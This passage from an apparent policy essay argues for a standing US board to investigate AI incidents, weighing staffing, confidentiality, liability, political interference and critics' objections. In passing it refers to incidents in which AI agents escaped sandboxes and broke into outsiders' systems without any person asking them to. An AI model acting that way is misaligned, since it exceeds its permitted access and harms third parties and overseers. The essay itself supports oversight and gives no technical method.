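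Finding enough experts would be harder. CISA, which would house the board under the ROOT CAUSE Act, has lost nearly 1,000 employees, about a third of its staff, since January 2025, according to Democratic lawmakers cited in MeriTalk's *House Dems Introduce Bill to Assess CISA Workforce Gaps*. Relying on nonprofits would not solve the problem. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports Congressman Josh Gottheimer's argument that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He was talking about testing models before release, but the same shortages would affect incident reviews.

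Under a companion to the ROOT CAUSE Act, the board would recruit specialists from companies, universities and national laboratories. It could also borrow the developer's engineers under something like the NTSB's party system. A permanent team would at least build experience, whereas investigators a company invites for six days have to learn its systems each time.

Developers have legitimate secrets, and a report that described a route out of a sandbox could help someone repeat the attack. This is an argument for a standing body as much as against one, because a board with cleared staff and secure premises could read material that a company would never send to a nonprofit. The board could publish the timeline and its judgement while withholding the technical details, and it, rather than the company, would decide what to cut. Congress would have to write that power into the law, since the old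 board lacked it.

The most serious objection is that companies may report less, or write less down, if a report can lead to a subpoena. Both proposed boards would avoid findings of liability, but that may not reassure a company's lawyers, because someone suing the company could use the facts in the board's report. In aviation, a US law addresses this by barring the NTSB's reports from civil suits for damages, although the underlying facts can still come out in court. Markey's bill would also set up a voluntary, anonymous system for reporting near misses. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* would create a voluntary programme for reporting flaws in AI through the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Voluntary systems are good for collecting small warnings, but they should supplement, not replace, a duty to report breaches of outsiders'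 systems.

A government can also shut a board down or fill it with allies, as the dismissals of January 2025 showed. Fixed terms, Senate approval and a limit on members from one party would make this harder but not impossible, since a president might still try to remove members early and Congress could cut the budget. The board could also publish interim findings, so that dismissing its members halfway through a review would not suppress everything it had learned. Politicians could still influence which incidents the board chose to review, but automatic criteria like the nuclear regulator's would help prevent this.

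Some critics doubt that a new body is needed. At a House hearing on 2 December, Congressman Eric Burlison asked where existing laws fell short and warned that a regulation that took two or three years to write might be out of date by the time it was finished. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, also quotes Neil Chilson of the nonprofit Abundance Institute. Chilson argued that the incidents "trace back to human decisions", such as who designed the sandboxes and supervised the runs, and that the law could hold those people to a standard of reasonable care.

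Burlison's warning applies more strongly to detailed technical rules than to a board, which could investigate whatever technology existed at the time. Existing law also has gaps. The main US hacking statute requires intent, and in many of these cases no person asked the agent to break in. Chilson is right about human decisions, but courts and enforcement agencies look for violations, so they have little reason to study a poor but lawful decision, or a good one that other companies could copy.

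Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the scientists' letter. He thinks the recent incidents point mainly to engineering mistakes, not to a threat to humanity's existence. He may be right, but that is a weak reason not to investigate them. The NTSB spends much of its time on engineering mistakes, and its reports are useful even though aircraft pose no such threat.
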